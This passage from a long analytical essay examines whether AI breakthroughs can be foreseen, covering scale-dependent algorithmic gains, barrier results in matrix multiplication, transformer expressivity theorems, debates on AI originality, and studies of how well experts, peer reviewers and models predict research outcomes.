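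The total is very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made that gap 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their abstract at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930, about twice the figure in the revised paper. The finding that the two large changes account for most of the total is more robust, because their share was close to 90% in both versions and they remained dominant in the sensitivity tests.

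The total behind that share also leaves out better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Their oldest design was already a transformer, so the study does not replicate the LSTM comparison, but it also found that later changes to the transformer brought modest gains at small scale. Including a twelvefold gain from data in the total of 3,360 would lower the two large changes' share of the progress from 88% to about two-thirds. This estimate is rough because the two groups measured performance differently, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models.

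Another correction, by contrast, would make scale-dependent improvements more important than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman cites studies that found mixtures of experts to be scale-dependent too. One study put their gain at 7 with 10²² operations, and another put it at 20 with 10²⁰. These figures differ a good deal, but either would have that effect.

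A more awkward problem is that the LSTM had a single layer at every size, while the transformers gained layers as they got wider, so some of the difference in slope might come from depth. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse throughout the range they tested. That is reasonable evidence about small LSTMs of the kind people used before 2017, but it doesn't show what recurrent networks could do with better components and more layers.

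Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, tested a modern recurrent design with many layers. They trained 672 models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and the recurrent models reached a lower loss than ordinary transformers for the same compute across the whole range. Some of the team work for NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and the comparison did not include mixtures of experts. Still, the results make it hard to believe that recurrence itself gives a network a shallow scaling slope. The historical comparison still holds, because xLSTM did not exist in 2017, but attention may not fully explain the transformer's exponent, since the transformer combined it with other features, including the residual connections that make many layers trainable.

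Nobody seems to have repeated the LSTM comparison at a much larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper slope for transformers, and other work that found little difference in slope between architectures.

### Whether growing compute selected the methods

If the most valuable past improvements did need ever more compute to produce their gains, it might seem that progress would nearly stop if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute and algorithms of quality 100, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising the quality of the algorithms to 1,000 changes nothing, while raising compute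 to 100 instead gives 100 × 100 = 10,000. In this model, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress.

But Cunningham and colleagues also offer the rival explanation that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because compute was growing. They had little reason to look for an architecture whose advantage appears at 10²⁴ operations when nobody could afford 10²⁰, and they could not have confirmed that it worked. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors tend to work on what current conditions reward.

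Some evidence fits the rival explanation. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Away from the frontier, however, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50. So developers who wanted small, cheap models did find ways to use much less compute.

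But those savings may have depended on scale. One way to improve a small model is to train it on the output of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Without growth in compute, the field could use this method to improve small models only up to the level of the best model it already had.

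The two explanations fit the same historical curves but imply different outcomes under a compute limit. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, the past decade's record partly reflects where people chose to look, so it can't show that improvements for small budgets are rare.

### What an early trial can show

A trial at one size measures a method's gain only at that size. In the illustrative table, it would show the gain of 2 but not the exponent by which that gain grows to 80 at larger scale. A reviewer who calls the method incremental on this evidence has read it correctly, even if the method later becomes famous. But the trial provides no data on the exponent, so it cannot support a prediction that the method will never matter much.

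Forecasters can't assume that every modest result will grow with scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped when compute was limited but hurt once there was enough of it.

The better remedy is a scaling experiment, which compares the old and new methods at several sizes. In the illustration, a second test at 10¹⁸ operations would show whether the gain had stayed at 2 or grown to 5. At 10¹⁷, a growing gain would have reached only 3.2, which is harder to distinguish from 2 if the measurements are noisy.

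Such experiments can require little compute. The final runs of Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. A well-equipped laboratory could therefore probably have detected the steeper slope that same year, when the transformer appeared, and the retro transformer's exponent suggests that later refinements would not have been necessary. But the laboratory would have needed to know how to tune both kinds of network at every size, which researchers took years to learn.

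Scaling experiments can also mislead. One produced the 2020 rule for balancing data and model size, and later researchers traced the rule's error partly to the small models used. Experiments that track only loss will miss the benefit of changes such as RLHF, which make people rate a model's answers more highly. Epoch AI thinks RLHF would plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2.

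Other changes matter because they prevent failures that occur only in large runs. Patel and Han think this was the main contribution of much research on model design, which made more compute usable but saved little of it at small sizes. Across small runs the gain stays close to 1, with no trend to suggest that it will grow. Once the old method stops improving, no amount of compute lets it catch up, so *f*(*C*) is undefined.

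More compute makes a good idea easier to recognise. Tillman argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat the LSTM so clearly that anyone who tried it would notice. Larger budgets would then partly replace research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments well and drawing the right conclusions from them. Although someone still has to think of the idea and try it, this weakens the resource argument's premise that money does little for insight, at least where the hard part is recognising a good idea.

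## Whether a new concept can be foreseen at all

More compute makes a good idea easier to recognise once somebody has tried it, but forecasters would also like to know about ideas nobody has had yet. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict a radically new concept. They thought the obstacle was logical, so better data or cleverer forecasters would not remove it.

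### The invention of the wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre uses an example that he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains about the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that the prediction has failed, because somebody has just invented the wheel. The argument runs as follows:

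1. To predict an invention, a person has to say what it is.
2. To say what a radically new concept is, a person has to have the concept already.
3. A concept that somebody already has is not a future invention.
4. So nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept.

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper set out to refute Marxism and every other theory that claims to predict history by scientific laws. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, quotes his argument that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods, and that nobody can therefore predict history. In support of the second step, Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", though he admitted that this was not a proof. He also had a stricter argument,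 published in 1982, that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

MacIntyre's first premise is true only of detailed predictions, because people can also predict an invention by describing what it will do. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Somebody in the Stone Age could likewise have predicted an easier way to move heavy stones.

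The second premise applies better to algorithms than to machines. Describing television leaves most of the work of inventing it undone, whereas anyone who can write *y* = *x* + *F(x)* has the whole residual connection. But someone can write down the formula without foreseeing its success. The inventors of highway networks considered this design and chose gates instead.

The third premise leaves out the time an idea takes to spread. Popper used "knowledge" to mean roughly what people accept as part of science. Gallager had his decoding method in 1962, and he could have predicted that AI researchers would one day use a similar method for reasoning. The prediction would have been correct, and making it would not have given them the method.

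Mises Wire objects that Popper's premise is true only by definition, and compares him to a professor who tells students that they cannot know the answers to exam questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's statement is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, the argument about the wheel cannot show that AGI needs a concept nobody has.

Nobody can now describe in detail a concept that nobody has, but people can still forecast when it will arrive. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi suggests starting from Erlang distributions, which describe the wait until a given number of random events has happened. Suppose researchers find ideas of the right kind at random, one every eight years on average. If AGI needs one more, the chance of getting it within five years is about 46%. If it needs four, the chance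 is about 0.4%. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the ideas are. Tsvi put the median date for AGI at around 2075 while admitting to having "almost no idea" how much more understanding it would take.

### Proofs that a method cannot succeed

The best reply to Popper and MacIntyre is that people can know an idea is missing without knowing the idea. Sometimes they can prove it with a barrier result, which is a proof that no method in a certain family can solve a problem. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. The ancient Greeks had already found a way to do it with two marks on the ruler, so a small change in the tools is enough to get past this barrier.

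Matrix multiplication gives a more recent test. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger tables takes about *n*^2.81 multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any algorithm can approach, and many researchers expected it to be 2. Doubling *n* multiplies the work by 8 if the exponent is 3, by about 4.8 if it is 2.25, and by 4 if it is 2.

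For decades, the main approach was Strassen's laser method. It starts from a computation known to take few operations, combines many copies of it, and sets some of the variables to zero so that separate matrix multiplications remain. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd supplied the usual starting point, a family of computations with an adjustable whole number *q*. They reached an exponent of 2.3872, and then 2.3755 by starting from two copies combined into one. Later researchers used computers to analyse 4, 8, 16 and 32 copies, which lowered the exponent to 2.3728639 by 2014.

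This work looks like grind in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014) soon proved in *Fast Matrix Multiplication* that the same analysis could not reach an exponent of 2.3725, however many further doublings were used. A funder who read the proof would have known that more computers could improve the exponent by less than 0.0004 with this method. The line between engineering progress and conceptual breakthrough is very clear in this case, and people could use it in advance.

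But the limit applied to only one way of using the laser method. By 2024, researchers had passed that limit with a less symmetrical version of the same method, reaching about 2.3713.

Ambainis and colleagues had also studied a wider family, which they called the laser method with merging, and found a different limit for each value of *q*. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams widened the family again in *Further limitations of the known approaches for matrix multiplication* (2017), which allowed a more flexible way of extracting matrix multiplications than setting variables to zero. Their *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* (2018) defined a Universal Method that generalises every approach then known. Alman's *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (2018) proved a limit for that method starting from any of Coppersmith and Winograd's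 computations.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The earlier theorems give different answers to whether this had to involve something new:

| Family of methods | Proved limit | Is 2.25 out of reach? |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated doubling, *q* = 5** | 2.3725 | Yes |
| **Laser method with merging, *q* = 5** | 2.3078 | Yes |
| **Laser method with merging, *q* = 2** | 2.2540 | Yes, barely |
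| **Laser method with merging, *q* = 1** | 2.2387 | No |
| **Universal Method, any *q*** | 2.16805 | No |

Someone could prove that 2.25 needed a new idea if they took "the known approach" to mean the calculations of 2014, but not if they allowed *q* = 1. Nobody expected much from *q* = 1, because the analyses people could carry out gave only about 2.63, but *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020) listed a bound below 2.239 as conceivable with it. A barrier result shows what a family of methods can't do, and the wider the family, the weaker the limit tends to be. Boden's account of creativity had the same difficulty, since whether a discovery lies outside a conceptual space depends on who defines the space.

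### How new the 9/4 proof was

OpenAI's proof starts from the multiplication of polynomials, such as 2 + 3*t*, instead of Coppersmith and Winograd's computations. One of its main steps packs three tasks into one product. Suppose somebody wants to multiply the pair (2, 3) by 4, multiply it by 5, and also compute 2 × 6 + 3 × 7. Done separately, these take six multiplications. Now put the 4 and the 5 at the ends of a polynomial, and the 7 and the 6 in the middle, shrunk by a factor of a thousand:

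(2 + 3*t*)(4 + 0.007*t* + 0.006*t*² + 5*t*³) = 8 + 12.014*t* + 0.033*t*² + 10.018*t*³ + 15*t*⁴

The first two coefficients are approximately 4 times the pair, and the last two are approximately 5 times the pair. The middle coefficient, multiplied by a thousand, is 33, the answer to the third task. Evaluating both polynomials at five values of *t* and multiplying the two results at each value recovers all five coefficients, so the three tasks take five multiplications instead of six. Scaling by fixed constants doesn't count as a multiplication. A smaller factor makes the errors as small as one likes, and removing the errors entirely does not change the exponent.

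Multiplying polynomials by evaluating them and using approximate algorithms were both old techniques. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, nevertheless credit the proof with new ideas, although one step in their own version reminded them of the laser method. The original argument also relies on a framework Strassen published in 1988. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), by Rafael Pass, keeps the packing step, generalises it and reaches 9/4 by elementary means. Under Arthur's definition, packing polynomials is probably a new principle for multiplying matrices, though someone looking only at the worked example might call it a neat trick.

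Amanov and colleagues also proved a new barrier showing that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. In October, that could have meant that the next improvement needed another idea, but in November OpenAI proved that no further improvement is possible. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that any arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, for every *n* ≥ 2.

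This changes what we can conclude from the older barriers. Ambainis and colleagues had shown that their family of methods could not prove the exponent to be 2. Anyone who believed the exponent was 2 would have concluded that an idea was missing, but no idea could have achieved that exponent. A barrier shows that an idea is missing only if the goal is possible. That condition is easier to meet for general intelligence because, as Tsvi acknowledges, evolution has already produced it. Proving anything about the methods that AI companies use is harder.

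### Transformers that answer at once

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on transformers that read a question and answer it immediately. Such a transformer puts every question through the same number of layers, however long the question is. If the precision of its numbers grows only slowly with the length of the text, it can compute only what a certain type of circuit can. These circuits also have a fixed number of layers, and each gate counts its active inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

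Most theorists believe that such circuits cannot do some simple tasks that seem to require sequential steps. Suppose somebody repeatedly swaps two of five cups, and a model has to output each cup's final position. If the theorists are right, no transformer of this kind can do this for every number of swaps, however much data it trains on. Nobody has proved them right, so this barrier is less secure than the ones for the laser method.

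The limitation disappears if the model may write down the arrangement of the cups after each swap. Each word it writes gives it another pass through the layers, and it can read its notes back. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. It adds little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. A number of steps proportional to the length is enough to track the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, a slightly modified transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

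The first result applies only to transformers that answer at once. A critic who knew only that result could have wrongly concluded that transformers can't do certain reasoning at all, and that AGI must therefore need another architecture. But transformers could write out their working first without any change to the network. In 2022, researchers improved models' answers to many reasoning questions just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Many people would call that a trick. People were already using the technique before Merrill and Sabharwal showed how far it extends what a transformer can compute, so the theory didn't predict it.

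The theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting. Models needed further training to make good use of long chains of intermediate steps, and forecasters disagree about whether the resulting reasoning models were a breakthrough.

Demski's debate with Tsvi contains a smaller example of the same problem. Demski called it obvious that a transformer many times the size of a human brain could not match nested parentheses beyond some depth. This is true if the precision of the transformer's numbers is fixed. If the precision can grow slowly, as Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem allows, the theorem does not rule out matching parentheses to arbitrary depth, because circuits that count can do it.

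### The ability to originate ideas

Tsvi makes an informal claim of the same type. The family is roughly the language models of 2025 and the methods that produce them, and they lack the ability to originate ideas. Tsvi says someone gets an idea "originarily" when they arrive at it instead of copying it, so independent reinvention counts. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, whereas Tsvi thinks language models take the concept from human text.

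*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* adds that a model's concepts are fixed and partial. The model can combine them, but it doesn't rework them to fit new situations as people do. Tsvi also criticises the view that AGI needs only one more ingredient, such as self-play. AlphaZero used one form of self-play, but children's play and evolution use much richer forms, and having the first doesn't mean that anyone can soon build the others. The lack of a visible obstacle doesn't mean that either, just as a bridge doesn't stay up because nobody can see what would make it fall.

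Demski replied with evidence that models already show some originality. In an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the code for it. Tsvi thought this showed a model attaching a label to a concept it already had. Demski also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained transformers to about the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on about as much text as a person learns from. Tsvi answered, correctly, that GPT-2's level is much worse than a person's, but did not really address Demski's point that models with a basic inability to learn efficiently should not have reached even that level.

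Demski's most telling complaint was that this resembles "god-of-the-gaps" reasoning, in which God explains whatever science has not explained yet. People can keep redefining creativity as the things AI has not done. The complaint would be decisive if Tsvi had refused to name any test. But Tsvi listed three things that language models probably would not do in the next few years:

- Come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of human mathematicians.
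- Do insightful science on their own.
- Match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. Tsvi later thought the factor should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000.

The two also disagreed about whether AGI requires originality from the AI. Tsvi thought that most researchers never have the important kind of idea, and that ten times the spare time wouldn't produce such ideas ten times as fast. Demski asked why AI should be like that, when a programmer can often make an ordinary algorithm ten times faster by working at it. Demski also thought that a system with no ideas of its own might be enough if it could search all published ideas about AI, combine them and quickly turn them into working code. Belief propagation gives this some support, since the two halves of a valuable method sat in separate literatures for years. By the end, Demski's estimate of the chance of an intelligence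 explosion before 2030 had fallen from 50% to about 30%. Tsvi put the chance that the companies' current work would lead to AGI by then at less than 4%.

### What the proofs of 2026 show about originality

AI systems have since proved many theorems. These are better evidence than anything Tsvi and Demski had in 2025, though it is often unclear who had the idea. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, had shown that the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. The proof is correct either way, but whether the AI originated the approach depends a good deal on who is right.

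Even when there is no dispute, experts can find it hard to say whether an advance is a conceptual breakthrough. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI proof that starts where one of Yuen's papers stopped. Yuen thought that specialists in other fields probably knew the proof's techniques "in some collective fashion". But OpenAI's account of the reasoning also contained what Yuen called a "leap of intuition" about how to find a particular object. One could cite the first remark in support of Demski's theory of recombination and the second against Tsvi.

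The 9/4 proof is stronger evidence against Tsvi, because mathematicians took up one of its ideas. Pass generalised the packing of three tasks into one, and Maier reports that Houxi Lü extended the key step to other number systems. The November proof introduced further concepts, including a "price" for computations that behaves like a distance. If mathematicians find uses for these in unrelated problems, that would largely satisfy the first item on Tsvi's list, but not fully, because people had posed the problem decades earlier and Tsvi asked for many concepts.

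It is now hard to argue that AI systems originate nothing. Tsvi never quite argued this, and allowed that a trained model has a "tiny but nonzero" amount of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with the unfamiliar. Tsvi's claim is therefore about how much originality these systems have and whether it is enough, which makes it much less like a barrier result than it first appears. It also leaves room to raise the requirement after each success.

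A test that withholds a concept would be harder to dispute. Since reinvention counts as originating, researchers could train a model only on text from before some concept existed and see whether the model arrives at it. Patel proposes such a test for general relativity. The task must be worded carefully, because asking a model trained only on text through 1961 for "a way to pass messages between linked probabilities" reveals much of the idea behind belief propagation. It would be fairer to give the model the noisy signals and ask for a better way to decode them. Repeated successes across several fields would be strong evidence against Tsvi's view. Failures would support it only if the same model, trained on the same old text, did well on problems that the ideas of the time could solve. Otherwise, the model may have failed because it had too little training text.

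## How well researchers, reviewers and patent examiners judge ideas in advance

If experts can recognise an important idea as soon as somebody proposes it, forecasters could classify new work as it comes out, without waiting years to see its effects. Whether experts can do this depends on which quality they are judging: success (whether an idea works better than the alternatives), importance (how much it changes what other people do) or novelty (how far it departs from what people already knew). Residual connections succeeded immediately and became very important, but they weren't especially novel, since highway networks had appeared seven months earlier. Skill at judging one of these qualities is therefore weak evidence of skill at judging the others.

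### Picking the idea that works

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked judges to read descriptions of two competing methods, without their results, and pick the one that had won on more benchmarks. The pairs came from published papers and included, for example, two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each of 45 pairs about language models, spending about nine minutes per judgement. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 (48.9%), about what guessing would achieve.

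Because the sample is only 45, the experts' true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 63%. But there is little sign of hidden skill in the other results from the same test. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, while five people guessing at random would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The best expert on each topic scored 60.0% on average, but Wen and colleagues picked the best experts by their scores on these same pairs. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average about 69%.

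The outcomes were at least partly predictable. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and 77% of a full set of 1,585. Models without this training did no better than guessing. The descriptions apparently contained clues that the experts missed. However, all the pairs came from published papers, so they included few hopeless ideas, and few if any of the winners were candidates for a breakthrough.

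Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had experts score the same ideas before and after somebody tried them. Forty-three researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea that either a human expert or a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had proposed. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored them from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
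|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| **Excitement** | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| **Effectiveness** | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| **Overall** | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The fall in effectiveness scores is easy to explain, because the first reviewers had to guess whether the ideas would work. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the people who carried out the ideas changed only experimental details, so the methods were as new as before. Different reviewers scored the two stages, which may explain some of the fall, but the novelty score of the human ideas did not fall. Perhaps people find an idea less original once they know its results were disappointing. Scores before and after the ideas were carried out correlated only weakly in most cases, even though the average score of the human ideas hardly changed. All the ideas were about prompting language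 models, so they may not be typical of AI research.

### Why large effects look smaller beforehand

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show whether someone can tell a large improvement from a small one. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five AI models could predict how much a modification to a program would change its score, and in which direction. AI models had proposed 288 modifications to working programs for eight old machine-learning contests, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The researchers ran them all and analysed 269. The study again tests predictions of success, on small problems with training runs of at most fifteen minutes.

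The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, and its forecasts accounted for about half the variance in the outcomes (*R*² = 0.49). The worst, Kimi K3, got 69% of directions right, with an *R*² of 0.13. Some misses were large. For example, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in one setting of a program that identifies dog breeds, and expected this to make the program worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a loss, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so part of the error may be noise in the outcomes.

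All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Bansal and colleagues treat this as a systematic bias, but a forecaster with no bias would show the same pattern. Let *p* be a forecast and *y* the outcome. If the forecasts are well calibrated, *y* equals *p* plus an error unrelated to *p*, so the covariance of *p* and *y* is just the variance of *p*. The line that predicts forecasts from outcomes then has the slope

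Cov(*p*, *y*) / Var(*y*) = Var(*p*) / Var(*y*) = *R*²

A calibrated forecaster with an *R*² of 0.49 would therefore have a slope of 0.49, while Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61. When Opus 5.5 forecast a change of 1, the actual change averaged about 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.8, so its forecasts were slightly too extreme. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other four models.

The same arithmetic applies to spotting breakthroughs early. An idea that turns out to be exceptional will usually have looked only good beforehand, even to an unbiased judge, because part of what made it exceptional was not yet visible.

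Judges also do worse on ideas unlike those they have seen. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one AI model to propose improvements to language models and used another, which had records of real experiments, to predict how much each proposal would help. When the records stayed fixed while the proposals changed, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random. Running some of the new proposals and adding the results to the records largely prevented this. The test was harsh because the training favoured whatever the predictor overrated. Still, a conceptual breakthrough is by definition far from the existing record, so a judge that predicts ordinary experiments well may not predict breakthroughs well.

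Human experts seem to know when they can't predict a result. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026), experts predicted the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, answering a mixture of multiple-choice, numerical and written questions. They were right only about 20% of the time, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The AI models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. If this holds for AI research too, an expert's statement that a result can't be predicted deserves more attention than it usually gets.

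### Two committees, one paper

Conference reviewers have an easier task than the judges in these experiments, since they see the results. They also have to weigh success, importance and novelty together, usually in a single score. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and in 2021 their successors did it again. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the results:

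| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Papers that two committees judged** | 166 | 882 |
| **Papers that only one committee accepted** | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| **The same, if both had accepted at random** | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| **Accepted papers that the other committee turned down** | About half | About half |

These experiments measure consistency, which limits how accurate reviewers can be but doesn't show how accurate they are. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the longest reference lists.

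The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention, and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that this is only 8% better than choosing at random. The result is evidence against the idea that breakthroughs stand out clearly from good routine work, although the organisers also considered which papers would interest a broad audience. The transformer's favourable reviews in 2017 came from a single run of this process, and a second run might have gone differently.

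Reviewers disagree partly because they notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared the points that the two 2021 committees made about the same papers. When one committee made a point, the other made exactly the same point only one time in eight, and a loosely similar one about one time in three.

Reviewing may have become less informative since then. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a model to review scores at ICLR, another leading conference. The number of papers reviewed there grew from 4,833 for 2023 to 40,458 for 2027. They estimate that reviewers rejected one in eight of the best tenth of papers in 2023 and would reject one in four in 2027. "Best" here means the papers that many independent reviewers would rank highest, so these estimates also measure consistency.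 Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, found no robust trend in ICLR's decisions between 2017 and 2025. The two results are compatible because Arbuzov and colleagues used reviewers' scores from before any discussion, while Huang used the final scores. Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but it doesn't necessarily make them right. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees' average scores were hardly closer to each other after discussion than before.

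### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence tested whether reviewers recognise importance by counting the citations that the 2014 submissions had received seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation between the quality score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. Reviewers apparently recognised weak papers better than strong ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

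Besides rating quality, the 2014 reviewers marked each paper either as different enough to have a potentially major impact or as "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". For accepted papers, these marks had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, which is statistically significant but accounts for under 3% of the variation. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation with citations, 0.25, possibly because reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers and such papers also attract more citations.

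Noise partly explains the weak correlation of 0.16. The two committees' impact marks correlated at only 0.27. Dividing 0.16 by the square root of 0.27 gives about 0.31, an estimate of the correlation a panel large enough to remove the noise would achieve. This estimate is rough because the two correlations come from different sets of papers. Accepted papers are also harder to rank because they have already passed a selection. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.18, for the thousand most cited accepted papers in its data, an even more selected group.

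Authors seem to know something about how much their papers will be cited that reviewers don't. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked researchers with several submissions to ICML 2023 to rank their own papers just after the deadline, before any reviews existed. Over the 16 months from July 2023, the papers that authors had ranked first received twice as many citations as those they had ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were some author's first choice, which is well above chance, since at most 52% of all papers could have been anyone's first choice. Among an author's accepted papers, the one with the higher review score also tended to get more citations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, though reviewers had scored it below the same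 authors' other submissions.

This is the best evidence here that somebody can recognise importance early, but authors may promote their favourites, which brings citations. The result did hold after Su and colleagues allowed for self-citation and the timing of preprints. Authors are also poor judges of their papers in absolute terms. At NeurIPS in 2021, they typically gave their submissions a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26%. So authors can apparently pick out their own best idea, but a forecaster needs to know how that idea compares with other people's.

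### The disruption index

Citation counts measure how much attention a paper gets, and a popular survey or software package can get a great deal. The disruption index is an attempt to measure whether a paper replaced the work it built on. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, give the formula:

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

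*N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite the references but not the paper. *D* approaches 1 if people stop citing the older work once the new paper is out, and −1 if they always cite the two together.

Suppose a paper has two references. Over the next five years, five papers cite it but neither reference, two cite it along with one of its references, and three cite only the references. Then *D* = (5 − 2) / (5 + 2 + 3) = 0.3. If 990 more papers cite only one of the references, for unrelated reasons, *D* falls to 3/1,000, or 0.003, though the paper and its readers haven't changed. If the database has lost the paper's reference list, all seven papers that cite it are counted as citing it alone, and *D* becomes 1, the maximum.

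Petersen and colleagues argue that the first of these faults makes science look less disruptive over time, because reference lists keep getting longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. They criticise a well-known comparison of the disruption scores of Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA (0.96) and the 2001 paper on the human genome (−0.017). The 1953 paper cited six earlier works and the 2001 paper cited 452.

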